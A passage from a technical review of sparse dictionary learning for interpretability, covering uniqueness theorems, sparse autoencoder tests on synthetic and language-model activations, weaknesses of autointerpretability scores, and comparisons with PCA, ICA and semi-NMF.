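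For larger k, a single activation no longer reveals a direction. Inputs that share the same k active features fill out a k-dimensional subspace, and enough of them force the competing dictionary to have k atoms that span the same subspace. Hillar and Sommer then prove that a dictionary matching every one of these subspaces must match every direction. If the active values are random, k + 1 inputs for each possible set of k features are enough, for a total of

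(k + 1) × (number of ways to choose k features from n)

For n = 4,096 this comes to about 25 million inputs when k = 2, but about 10⁵⁵ when k = 20, far more than all the text ever written. Fewer inputs may also be enough, since Hillar and Sommer say there is room to improve these figures. The requirement that every combination occurs is harder to accept for a language model, because some features, such as "this sentence is in French" and "this sentence is in German", would almost never be active together.

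The theorem also assumes exact reconstruction, a known n and a known limit on k. Under its assumptions, any algorithm that reproduces the data within the sparsity limit has found the right dictionary, but the theorem does not guarantee that any particular algorithm will do so.

Hillar and Sommer describe an experiment on image patches that resembles reading features through a narrow layer. The experimenters compressed patches of 16 × 16 pixels to half their size with a random matrix and trained a sparse dictionary on the result. The dictionary atoms looked like noise in the compressed space, but the learned codes were still meaningful. Correlating them with the uncompressed patches produced small striped patterns, the same kind that sparse coding finds in ordinary photographs. One would expect feature directions in a network to look similarly meaningless even when their codes are meaningful.

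### A third atom for the three-feature layer

The layer with a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (1, 1)/√2 has a spark of 3, so the theorems cover inputs with one active feature. The activations from three such inputs, one for each feature, would be enough to determine the dictionary. But the features in the example are independent, so about 1% of the inputs with any active feature have two or three active.

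Plain NMF did not favor c as its third component, because every option gave zero error. Adding a penalty on the sum of absolute scores (an L1 penalty) favors c. We assume the penalty is weak enough for reconstruction to be almost exact. The table gives the penalty for each combination of features, first with only a and b as atoms and then with c added.

| Features on | Activation | Penalty with atoms a, b | Penalty with atoms a, b, c | Cheapest code with three atoms |
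|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | a |
| b | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | b |
| c | (0.71, 0.71) | 1.41 | 1 | c |
| a and b | (1, 1) | 2 | 1.41 | 1.41c (wrong) |
| a and c | (1.71, 0.71) | 2.41 | 2 | a + c |
| b and c | (0.71, 1.71) | 2.41 | 2 | b + c |
| a, b and c | (1.71, 1.71) | 3.41 | 2.41 | 2.41c (wrong) |

Adding the third atom lowers the average penalty by about 12%. No set of three unit-length atoms other than a, b and c gives as low a penalty on inputs with a single feature. This is because when a vector of length 1 is a weighted sum of unit-length atoms, the absolute weights add up to at least 1, and to exactly 1 only if the vector lies along an atom. Single-feature inputs outnumber the other active inputs by about 99 to 1, so the others have too little influence to change which dictionary has the lowest average penalty.

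The code is wrong whenever a and b are on together. Their sum, (1, 1), points exactly along c, and one atom at strength 1.41 has a lower total strength than two at strength 1. Unequal strengths cause the same problem. If a had strength 0.9 and b had 0.6, the code with the lowest total strength would be 0.3a + 0.85c, which still includes c even though c is off. The code is correct for a with c and for b with c, although no theorem above guarantees this for two active features.

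The errors are rare because a and b occur together on only 1 input in 10,000. The sparse code explains 99% of the variance of a and b and 98% of the variance of c, compared with 75% and 50% for the best linear readouts. This advantage depends on sparsity. As the features become more common, the sparse code explains a smaller share of the variance, and at a frequency of 20% it explains the same share as the linear readouts.

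Minimizing the penalty does not identify three as the right number of atoms. A fourth atom pointing along a + c would cut the penalty for that combination from 2 to 1.85. The average penalty would fall only slightly because the combination is rare, but it would still fall, and the new atom would represent a pair of existing features instead of a new one. If a and c often occurred together, the average would fall further. Hillar and Sommer's theorem avoids this problem by allowing the competing dictionary only n atoms.

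An SAE is further restricted because its encoder has only a single ReLU for each score. This is enough for a and b, since ReLU(x₁ − x₂) gives exactly the scores in the table for a, and ReLU(x₂ − x₁) gives those for b. But no single ReLU can reproduce the scores for c. When c is on, turning on a as well should leave c's score at 1, so x₁ must have zero weight. By the same argument, so must x₂, which would make the score constant. The encoder therefore has to give up accuracy on some inputs. For example, 2.41 × ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is right whenever only one feature is on, but returns 3.41 instead of 1 when a and c are both on. This score explains about 82% of the variance of c.

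Theorems about SAEs include both positive and negative results on recovering the true features. According to Shi and colleagues, Chen and colleagues proved in 2025 that one variant recovers the features if the activations follow a particular statistical model. In the same year, Cui and colleagues found that the best solutions of the SAE objective match the true features only under strict sparsity conditions. In 2026, Tang and colleagues showed that the objectives used for SAEs and related methods can fail to determine a unique dictionary. All three results depend on the assumed model of the data, and a readable description of an atom is not evidence that a real layer satisfies that model.

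## Sparse autoencoders on data whose features are known

Researchers can use artificial activations to check whether training an SAE finds the right dictionary, which the theorems on unique dictionaries do not establish. They choose the feature directions as the columns of W, generate activations x = Wf, train an SAE on x alone, and compare its atoms with those columns.

### Near-complete recovery in 2022

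Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tested sparse autoencoders on data with known features in 2022, and *Explaining "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders"* describes the test step by step. They drew n = 512 random directions in d = 256 dimensions as the features. About five features were active on each input, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Some features were more common than others, and some pairs tended to occur together.

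The SAE learned by minimizing

(1/d)‖x − Dc‖² + (α/m) Σ|cⱼ|

where c holds the scores, the columns of D are the m atoms, each of length 1, and α is the strength of the sparsity penalty. The true directions do not appear in this formula, so nothing rewarded the SAE directly for finding them. To score recovery, Sharkey's team took the cosine between each true direction and its closest atom, then averaged over all the features. Perfect recovery scores 1, while random atoms would score about 0.2.

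With 512 atoms, recovery was nearly complete for α between about 0.03 and 0.3. With a weaker penalty, the SAE could still reconstruct the activations well, but its atoms no longer matched the features. Recovery stayed nearly complete with up to eight times as many atoms as features, but larger dictionaries needed a larger α. This is at least partly because the formula averages the penalty over the atoms, so adding atoms weakens it.

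*Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* reports an independent replication and mentions two more. The result had slightly surprised Sharkey's team, who had thought an SAE might reconstruct the data well using the wrong directions.

The results were less clear on a language model with 31 million parameters. In the artificial data, some atoms were never active once the dictionary was larger than necessary, so the team hoped to estimate n by enlarging the dictionary until such atoms appeared. In the language model, none appeared even with a dictionary of 102,400 atoms, and dictionaries of different sizes contained largely different directions. The team later suspected that it had not trained these SAEs for long enough.

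### Good reconstruction with the wrong atoms

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They noted that earlier tests typically used about twice as many atoms as dimensions, while SAEs for language models often use at least 32 times as many. They therefore generated data from n = 3,200 features, each a random direction in d = 100 dimensions. An average of 20 features were active on each input, with typical values around 1. The SAEs had 3,200 atoms and a target of 20 active atoms, matching the data.

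The team tried four kinds of SAE:

- TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest scores on each input.
- BatchTopK keeps the largest scores across a batch of inputs, so the number can vary from one input to the next.
- JumpReLU sets every score below a learned threshold to zero.
- Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries, so the first atoms must also reconstruct the activations by themselves.

A feature counted as recovered if its cosine similarity with some atom was above 0.8. This standard is lenient, since it allows the two directions to differ by up to 37 degrees.

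When all features were equally common, BatchTopK and JumpReLU explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. Matryoshka recovered one feature, while TopK recovered 99.9% of them.

In a second version, the most common features were active on about one input in 16 and the rarest on about one in 300,000. BatchTopK and JumpReLU now explained 71% of the variance. JumpReLU recovered 225 features (7%) and BatchTopK 297 (9%), almost all of them among the most common. TopK recovered 43% of the features.

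These percentages weight every feature equally, whereas reconstruction error depends more on the common features. In this data, the most common 7% of features account for half of all feature activity, and the most common 43% account for about 99%. Representing the rest would therefore reduce an SAE's reconstruction error very little. If TopK found the most common features, it missed more than half of the features but only about 1% of the activity. That would still be a serious failure for someone looking for a rare feature.

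With so many atoms, good reconstruction doesn't require the right directions. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the one closest to a given activation typically has a cosine of about 0.35 with it, so that one atom can account for about 12% of the activation's squared length. If each further atom removed a similar share of the remainder, 20 atoms would account for about 90%. An SAE's simple encoder may not choose atoms that well, but explaining 67% or 71% of the variance is weak evidence that the atoms are correct.

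These failures are consistent with the uniqueness theorems, which assume exact reconstruction with a sparse code. BatchTopK and JumpReLU left about a third of the variance unexplained. When the features were equally common, TopK found nearly all the directions, so the activations contained enough information to locate them. The other three kinds of SAE therefore failed on that data because of how they were built and trained.

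### Why the 2022 test was easier

The two experiments differ in the kind of SAE, the ratio of features to dimensions, the number of active features and the measure of recovery, so comparing them cannot isolate a single cause. But a high ratio of features to dimensions does not by itself prevent recovery. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) placed 4,096 features in 128 dimensions, the same ratio of 32 that Korznikov and colleagues used, with three features active in each input. A new training algorithm, GBA, recovered nearly all 4,096 features.

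Interference is a more likely explanation. The table shows the typical size of the interference when a feature is read out along its true direction, as a fraction of an active feature's average value.

| Data | n | d | Active per input | Interference | Directions recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharkey's team | 512 | 256 | 5 | 0.16 | Nearly all |
| *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* | 4,096 | 128 | 3 | 0.15 | Nearly all, with GBA |
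| Korznikov and colleagues, equal frequencies | 3,200 | 100 | 20 | 0.5 | 99.9% with TopK, 0.1% or less with the others |
| Korznikov and colleagues, unequal frequencies | 3,200 | 100 | 20 | 0.5 | 43% with TopK, 7% to 9% with the others |

At 0.16, an inactive feature will almost never read as high as a typical active one, but at 0.5, dozens of the 3,180 inactive features will read higher on any given input. If an encoder knew the true directions and kept the 20 highest readings, only about a third of them would belong to active features. TopK's 99.9% therefore applies only to the directions it found, and its scores may still have been wrong on many inputs.

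The 2022 data would also be easier for sparse optimization. The expression k log(n/k), which sets the width it needs, is about 23 for the 2022 data, where the layer has 256 dimensions, and 102 for Korznikov and colleagues' data, where the layer has 100. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* found in synthetic tests that SAEs generally do not recover all the features unless the features are extremely sparse.

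We do not know where real networks fall on this scale, because we do not know how many features are active at a time. If a layer with 2,304 dimensions had 160 equally strong features active at once, interference would be about 0.26, between the values in the two experiments. But 160 is a setting that researchers choose for an SAE.

### Features that depend on one another

Korznikov and colleagues' artificial features were independent, unlike features in real data. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 features active per input. Many features form hierarchies, as if a "golden retriever" feature could be active only when a "dog" feature was. Others exclude one another or tend to occur together.

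The SAEs had only 4,096 atoms, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that SAEs for language models also have fewer atoms than the model has features. The SAEs therefore could not recover every feature, and mixing several features in one atom could reduce the reconstruction error. The benchmark tests how well SAEs perform with too few atoms, while Korznikov and colleagues' experiment tests whether SAEs recover the features when they have enough atoms.

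Of the five kinds of SAE tested, Matryoshka learned atoms that matched the true directions best, although it reconstructed the activations poorly. The most accurate reconstructions came from matching pursuit, which picks atoms one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before picking the next, but its atoms matched the directions poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions to increase the overlap between features, matching pursuit explained more of the variance while its atoms matched the features less well. A better encoder can therefore make reconstruction quality a less reliable measure of feature recovery, because it can reconstruct activations from more combinations of the wrong atoms.

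The benchmark also used the F1 score to measure whether atoms were active on the right inputs. The score is 1 if an atom is active exactly when its matching feature is. The best SAEs reached about 0.88, while linear classifiers trained with the correct answers averaged 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features. Linear readouts could therefore detect these features well, but the SAEs did not fully use that information.

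Korznikov and colleagues ran their four kinds of SAE on this benchmark too. With 100 active atoms, TopK explained 95% of the variance, and the average cosine between a feature and its closest atom was 0.83. BatchTopK explained 89%, but its average cosine was 0.49. Matryoshka had the lowest average cosine, 0.38, although it had done best in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's test. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso matched each atom with a different feature and averaged over those pairs, which may partly explain the reversal.

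### Random directions on real activations

Researchers have to rely on indirect tests for real activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) checked several of them on the artificial benchmark, using a "perfect" SAE whose atoms were 4,096 of the true directions and whose scores were exact. Shi and colleagues report that this SAE ranked below 11 of 35 trained SAEs on one standard test.

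Korznikov and colleagues took a different approach. They trained SAEs on the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B but prevented part of each SAE from learning:

- In the frozen decoder, the atoms stay at random directions.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each atom can move but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
- In the frozen encoder, the weights that compute the scores stay random, while the thresholds and atoms learn.

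If the usual tests measure whether an SAE has learned the right features, a fully trained SAE should do much better than these versions. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 atoms, about 160 of them active at a time, on the 2,304-dimensional activations at layer 12 of Gemma. Probing measures how accurately the most relevant atom, or the five most relevant, can predict a concept, such as the language of a text. Causal editing tests whether changing the scores can alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others.

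| Version | Variance explained | Probing, one atom | Probing, five atoms | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Autointerpretability measures how well a language model can predict where an atom is active from a written description alone. The soft-frozen decoder scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. The frozen encoder did worse, with only about 30% of its atoms scoring above 0.7.

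Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the restricted SAEs match fully trained ones, but no single restricted version matches them on every test. The frozen decoder comes closest on single-atom probing but does much worse on causal editing, where the soft-frozen decoder does best. The frozen decoder's random directions have roughly the same covariance as the real activations, so they contain some information about the data.

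Soft-frozen atoms can still align partly with features, even though they must stay close to their random starting directions. An atom with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In 2,304 dimensions, a random start is nearly perpendicular to any given feature, so every atom can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with a feature. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an arbitrary feature direction has almost no chance of lying within the allowed range of any atom, which rules out close alignment but not partial alignment. When they raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, which lowers the possible cosine with a feature to about 0.3, the single-atom probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the causal editing score from 0.73 to 0.68.

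Probing and autointerpretability depend on when an atom is active, which the encoder determines. When the decoder is frozen, the encoder can still learn to activate atoms on the right inputs, even though the atoms point in random directions. When the encoder is frozen, there are 73,728 random readouts, so some will match a given concept fairly well by chance.

These results show that good scores on the tests are weak evidence that an SAE has learned the correct directions, but they do not show that trained SAEs have learned the wrong ones. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs. They also argue that TopK's success on artificial data does not carry over to language models, because restricted TopK SAEs score close to fully trained ones there too. But if we cannot use the tests to determine whether an SAE has learned the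 right directions, we cannot use them to determine whether a TopK SAE has.

Shi and colleagues point out that only layer 12 is informative on the causal editing test, because both trained and restricted SAEs scored near 0.5 at the other two layers that Korznikov and colleagues tested. They also note that in a separate study of how GPT-2 small predicts the right name to complete a sentence, a frozen decoder was much worse than a trained one at controlling which name the model predicted.

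Models that play board games provide a middle ground, because researchers know many of the properties that the network should represent. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 study that tried to reconstruct chess positions from SAE scores. The best SAEs reached 0.85 out of 1, compared with 0.01 for SAEs trained on a network with random weights and 0.98 for linear classifiers. The SAEs had therefore captured some, but not all, of the available information that the network had learned. But researchers can reconstruct a position correctly even if the SAE's atoms do not point along the true feature directions.

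### The most that a basis could find

*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) runs PCA, ICA and NMF alongside SAEs, but on the activations of a network that describes places on Earth, where the true directions are unknown. For the artificial data, we can still work out the best possible result for PCA or ICA. (Standard NMF does not apply, because activations made from random directions contain negative numbers.)

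In the 2022 data, a basis could give at most 256 of the 512 features their own components. Even if those components were exactly right, the average recovery score would be only about 0.6, well below what the SAE achieved. In Korznikov and colleagues' data, the limit is 100 of 3,200 features, or about 3%. The SAEs that recovered 225 and 297 features exceeded this limit, though they missed more than 90% of the features. But when all features were equally common, the same two kinds of SAE recovered only three features, so having an atom for every feature does not guarantee that training will find the right directions.

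## PCA, ICA and sparse dictionaries compared in small language models

Nobody knows the true feature directions in a language model, so researchers can't directly measure how well a method recovers them. In autumn 2023, two teams compared methods by checking how easily a person or another language model could describe each direction, and how the network's output changed when they edited activations along it. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did well on both measures. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) credits this early success with making SAEs the dominant way to break down a language model's activations.

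### How a description gets a score

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) studied Pythia-70M, a six-layer language model with 70 million parameters. Some later papers cite the study under Huben's name, following the author order of the conference version (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024). At each layer, the team trained an SAE with 1,024 atoms on the residual stream (d = 512). They compared its atoms with PCA components, ICA components, the 512 coordinates themselves and random directions.

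They took 150 directions from each method and computed an autointerpretability score for each one. OpenAI researchers had introduced the procedure for neurons earlier that year:

1. Record how active the direction is on every token of 50,000 text fragments, each 64 tokens long, and convert the values to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
2. Show GPT-4 five of the 20 fragments with the highest activity, and have it write a description of what activates the direction.
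3. Give only the description to GPT-3.5, and have it predict the activity on each token of ten new fragments. The direction is highly active in five of these, and the other five are random.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and actual activity, which is the score.

A perfect prediction scores 1, and a useless description scores about 0. Among the first five atoms at layer 1, one for the numeral 5 scored 0.57 and one for the letter W scored 0.55, but one described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11. A low score can mean that the atom mixes several things, or only that GPT-4 described it badly.

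Scoring active and random fragments together can also mislead. In a preliminary test at layer 2, SAE atoms scored no better than the raw coordinates. Some coordinates stay high throughout a fragment, such as one made up mostly of numbers. A description like "numeric values" then helps GPT-3.5 separate active fragments from random ones, even if it explains nothing about the differences between tokens within a fragment. When the team scored the two kinds of fragment separately, the atoms scored higher than the coordinates on both.

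### Results by layer

In the full study, SAE atoms scored far higher than every alternative in the early layers, but their lead shrank with depth. ICA scored about as well as the SAE at layer 4, the second-to-last layer, and the SAE was barely ahead in the final layer. All the methods scored lower on random fragments alone, but the SAE still led, especially in the early layers.

ICA was the best of the alternatives, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest this is because it looks for directions with heavy-tailed activity. Interference from many features should be roughly normally distributed, so a direction that isolates one sparse feature should stand out by its heavy tails. Among the SAE atoms, scores rose slightly with the skew and kurtosis of an atom's activity, with correlations between 0.15 and 0.24. The correlation with variance, the quantity PCA maximizes, was only 0.02. In the preliminary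 test, on a layer with 2,048 neurons, the first 30 or so principal components were easy to interpret, but the rest were no easier to interpret than neurons.

The narrow gap in the final layer may reflect the test more than the directions. Features near the output may be easier to explain by the tokens they promote than by the tokens that activate them, but the test gave GPT-4 only the activating tokens. Using evidence unavailable to the scoring procedure, Cunningham and colleagues found an atom in the final layer that promotes closing parentheses, and traced it to earlier atoms by switching those off one at a time.

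Apart from its direction, an atom also has the advantage of sparsity. Its ReLU and learned threshold set its activation to zero on most tokens, whereas a PCA or ICA component has a nonzero score on nearly every token. Imposing similar sparsity on PCA and ICA, by keeping only the K largest components on each token, with K set to the average number of active atoms in an SAE, closed only a small part of the gap.

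### An unequal test for ICA

The team fitted PCA on as much data as the SAEs, which were generally trained on 5 to 50 million activation vectors. ICA converged slowly, so they fitted it on about 4 million. The smaller sample may not have mattered much. Once 512-dimensional data are whitened, ICA has to find a rotation with 130,816 angles, and 4 million vectors give about 30 for each angle.

Poor convergence is more likely to have hurt the 2023 ICA baseline. Liu and Han, who obtained better ICA fits in 2026, describe that baseline as an unoptimized program running on an ordinary processor. They also report that a naive version of the same algorithm fails to converge on many layers of modern language models.

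ICA components also have a positive and a negative end, and each end can mark a different feature, as in the earlier example of two features on one line. GPT-4 wrote its description of each component from the fragments with the highest activity, so it would have missed anything at the negative end. An SAE would need two atoms for the same line, but each would get its own description.

### Small dictionaries scored as well as large ones

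The limit of d components cannot explain why PCA and ICA scored worse than the SAE, which had twice as many atoms as the layer had dimensions. Cunningham and colleagues also trained dictionaries of other sizes, and even those with fewer atoms than dimensions scored about as well as the larger SAE.

This makes sense because the score measures the quality of individual directions. If a layer stores 5,000 features and a method finds 200 of them perfectly, a sample of 150 components could score very well even though the method missed the other 4,800. The larger dictionaries reconstructed the activations better, so at similar scores per atom they accounted for more of what the layer contains.

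No sparse dictionary captured everything in the activations. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced Pythia-70M's layer 2 activations with an SAE's reconstruction, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about the next token, and a value of 25 is equivalent to guessing among 25 equally likely tokens. PCA or ICA with all 512 components would leave perplexity at 25, because both reproduce the activations exactly. Cunningham and colleagues also varied the sparsity penalty and found a smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, with no penalty value that clearly produced the right dictionary. They took this as some evidence against a single correct sparse description, though they thought many more experiments would be needed to confirm it.

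### Changing one name in a sentence

A direction that is easy to describe may not be useful for changing what the network does. Cunningham and colleagues tested this on a larger model, Pythia-410M, using sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which the model should complete with "Bob". They edited the activations to make the model behave as if the sentence had mentioned Vanessa instead of Bob.

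The team ran the model on both versions and recorded every atom's score at every token. They then ran the original sentence again and replaced each activation vector x at one layer with

x′ = x + Σⱼ (c̄ⱼ − cⱼ)Dⱼ

where Dⱼ is atom j, cⱼ is its score on the original sentence and c̄ⱼ is its score on the Vanessa version. The sum covers only the atoms chosen for editing. A search procedure ranked the atoms so that each additional one usually brought the output closer to the output for the Vanessa version. The team measured the remaining difference by the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical.

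At layer 11, it took fewer SAE atoms than PCA components to bring the output equally close to the target, and the SAE edits changed the activations less. But editing all the PCA components reproduces the target activation exactly, while editing all the SAE atoms still leaves a difference because of the SAE's reconstruction error. This difference was larger for the sparser dictionaries.

A control dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty did not show the gain over PCA, although it was also an autoencoder with a ReLU. So the gain came from sparsity, not from the autoencoder's design.

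Sparsity partly guarantees this result. Only a few atoms are active at any token, so only a few can differ between the two sentences, while nearly every principal component will differ at least slightly. Needing fewer edits is therefore weak evidence that the atoms match the network's own features. The smaller size of the edits is better evidence, because it suggests that the chosen atoms separated the change of name from other differences in the activations. The experiment did not include ICA, which was the strongest alternative on descriptions, and the control does not show whether the dictionary needed more than d atoms.

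### What 512 atoms missed

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, tested dictionary size more directly. They trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, then trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 atoms on 8 billion of its activation vectors. The smallest dictionary has as many atoms as the layer has neurons, so it shows what a sparse method can do with the maximum number of components available to PCA and ICA. The team compared atoms with neurons but did not run PCA or ICA.

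Most of the analysis concerns a dictionary with 4,096 atoms. One author rated a sample of atoms and neurons for interpretability without knowing which was which. The median rating was 12 out of 14 for atoms and 0 for neurons. One atom responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the atom is active. The neuron most correlated with this atom responds to a mixture of languages.

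Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, so a method that outperforms them does not show that the layer stores more than 512 features. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a single on/off neuron in a network that must predict which of four equally likely tokens comes next. If the neuron detects one token, the network's average prediction loss is about 0.8. If it detects either of two, the loss falls to about 0.7, so training favors the polysemantic neuron.

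The comparison between dictionary sizes is more informative. With 512 atoms, the SAE already found recognizable features, including ones for French, German, hexadecimal numbers and text in capitals. Larger dictionaries made finer distinctions:

| Text | With 512 atoms | With more atoms |
|---|---|---|
| Base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits | One atom for all of it | With 4,096 atoms, one mainly for letters, one for digits and one for strings that encode ordinary text |
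| "The" in technical writing | One atom for "the" in mathematical prose | With 16,384 atoms, separate ones for machine learning, for algebra and topology, and for gravitation and field theory |
| "MERCHANTABILITY or FITNESS FOR A PARTICULAR PURPOSE", from software licenses | No atoms specific to the phrase | In the larger dictionaries, a sequence of atoms that together follow the phrase |

Some of these distinctions affect the network's predictions. The tokenizer would merge two neighboring digits into one token, so a single-digit token in base64 is never followed by another digit. The atom for digits lowers the chance of a digit coming next, while the atom for letters does not. The atom for "the" in machine learning raises the chance of words such as "dataset" and "classifier", while the general mathematical atom raises the chance of "denominator" and "theorem". A dictionary with only one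 atom for each group cannot represent these differences.

The number of features the layer stores is harder to determine, because a dictionary can have more atoms than the layer has features. Suppose the layer had one feature for each of 100 common words and one for each of 100 subjects. These 200 features would fit in 512 dimensions without superposition, but a large dictionary could assign an atom to each of the 10,000 combinations of a word and a subject. A sparsity penalty encourages this, as it favored a fourth atom for a + c in the three-feature layer.

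Bricken and colleagues considered this possibility but thought at least some of the combinations were real. If the layer stored "the" and physics separately, their effects on the next token would roughly add, promoting both words that follow "the" and words common in physics. A feature dedicated to the combination could promote physics nouns specifically. The license phrase is stronger evidence that the layer represents very specific things, since it is hard to see how a few general features would combine to follow one exact wording.

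Rarer features also kept appearing as the dictionaries grew, which suggests that even the largest was incomplete. The 4,096-atom dictionary preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions, and the 131,072-atom dictionary preserved 94.5%. Both had the same sparsity penalty, so the improvement came from the additional atoms. But the 512 raw neurons preserve 100%, so this percentage is useful only for comparing sparse descriptions with each other.

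The method finds similar atoms in separately trained networks, which is some evidence that the atoms are not arbitrary. The team trained a second transformer from a different random start and found the closest match to each atom. The median correlation between an atom and its match was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Some of the similarity could come from the training text that the networks shared.

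### Good scores from untrained networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether high scores show that an SAE has found something the network learned. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They scored descriptions of the SAE features with fuzzing, a test in which a language model is given text with certain tokens marked and judges whether the marks fit the description.

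In many settings, the random copies scored about as well as the trained models. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, so a token no longer had a consistent representation. Scores then fell to about chance.

The good scores may have come from atoms that were active on just one token, such as "trainers" or "small", since these are easy to describe. The random copies used as a control had many such atoms. An untrained network still carries token information because it starts from the same vector each time a token appears. If x = Wf, multiplying by any matrix A gives Ax = (AW)f, a sum of the same features along new directions. Heap and colleagues also found that random nonlinear layers can make their input look sparser than it was.

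These models have vocabularies of tens of thousands of tokens, far more than their number of dimensions, d. If we count each token as a feature, even an untrained transformer stores more than d features at its input. An SAE can therefore find more than d describable directions in an untrained network, so finding them in a trained one is not evidence of learned superposition.

Bricken and colleagues had already seen part of this problem in 2023, when they shuffled the weights of their one-layer transformer and trained an SAE on the result. The appendix of *Towards Monosemanticity* reports a higher median autointerpretability score for the random network when the test was predicting where an atom is active, again because of single-token atoms. Heap and colleagues nevertheless cite the experiment as one in which autointerpretability scores did separate trained from random networks. The trained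 network did better when a person rated the atoms and when a language model used each description to judge which tokens the atom promotes. Median accuracy on the latter test was 74% for atoms from the trained network and 50%, or chance, for atoms from the random one.

Trained and random models also differ in how many different tokens activate an atom. In trained models, the atoms' activity spread over more tokens in later layers, and some atoms that responded to many different tokens still had good descriptions. In random models, activity stayed concentrated on one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues claim only that average scores do not show what SAEs learn from trained networks, not that SAEs learn nothing from them.

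### Problems with the scoring itself

Later work found that the scores depend heavily on how researchers compute them. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) varied the test text, the choice of examples, the model writing the descriptions and the wording of the descriptions, and attributes most of the variation in scores to such choices. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), it is also hard to show statistically significant differences between kinds of SAE using autointerpretability.

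Some fuzzing tests can be passed without a description. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), a small model trained without descriptions reached 83% of the score that the same model reached when trained with them. One cause is that researchers often cut each example so that the atom's strongest activation falls on the middle token. On one set of test items, the rule "answer yes if the middle token is marked" scored 0.979. Such a shortcut probably does not explain Heap and colleagues' result, because it should have raised the scores in their control too.

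### Which of the 2023 conclusions hold up

These problems affect the scores themselves more than the comparison between methods. Cunningham and colleagues applied every method to the same trained model and scored the results the same way, so PCA and ICA could have found the same single-token patterns as the SAE. The finding that SAE atoms were easier to describe in the early layers therefore still holds. Single-token atoms may explain some of the SAE's lead, though nobody measured how much. This explanation would fit the lead's decline in later layers, where trained networks have fewer such atoms.

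The editing experiment does not depend on descriptions, so the advantage of a sparse dictionary over PCA on that task also holds. The evidence from *Towards Monosemanticity* that atoms affect the output as their descriptions predict still holds too, since atoms from the shuffled network failed that test.

A high average score is no longer evidence that an SAE has found features the network learned, and we cannot determine whether n exceeds d by counting the atoms we can describe. The best evidence from 2023 that 512 directions are too few is the fine distinctions that changed the one-layer model's predictions, but these come from selected examples in a very small network.

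The SAE's advantage over ICA is the least certain result. ICA matched the SAE at layer 4 even though the program used to fit it was poor, and the editing experiment did not test ICA. A better fit could narrow the gap in the early layers, but ICA would still be limited to 512 components.

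## Semi-non-negative factorization of language-model neurons

Neither team in 2023 tested NMF, which researchers had mostly applied to image and game-playing networks. In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025; conference version 2026) applied a variant, semi-NMF, to language models and reported that its components steer a model's output better than SAE atoms do. They used at most 500 components, in layers with up to 14,336 neurons. If so few components can steer a model better than an SAE, an overcomplete dictionary may not be necessary.

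### Groups of neurons

Each layer of a transformer contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which computes the activations of d neurons and uses them to update the residual stream. If neuron i has activation xᵢ and output vector vᵢ, the MLP adds Σᵢ xᵢvᵢ to the stream. Shafran and colleagues assume that a concept corresponds to a group of neurons that are active together. To find such groups, they put the activation vector of each token in a column of a matrix A, the transpose of X, and look for a factorization

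A ≈ ZY subject to Y ≥ 0

Each column of Z is a direction in neuron space that can use only a few neurons, and the matching row of Y holds the column's score on every token. Multiplying a column by the neurons' output vectors gives the direction it writes to the residual stream.

Plain NMF would also require Z ≥ 0, but then the product ZY could never be negative, and neuron activations in these models can be. In GPT-2, the negative values are small. In Llama and Gemma, the MLP multiplies two signals to get each activation, so large negative values are common, and setting them to zero, as Ecco does, would discard much of the data. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) had already dropped the constraint on Z for the same reason. The scores stay non-negative, as in plain NMF.

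Dropping the sign rule on Z makes the answer less unique. For any two components,

z₁y₁ + z₂y₂ = z₁(y₁ + y₂) + (z₂ − z₁)y₂

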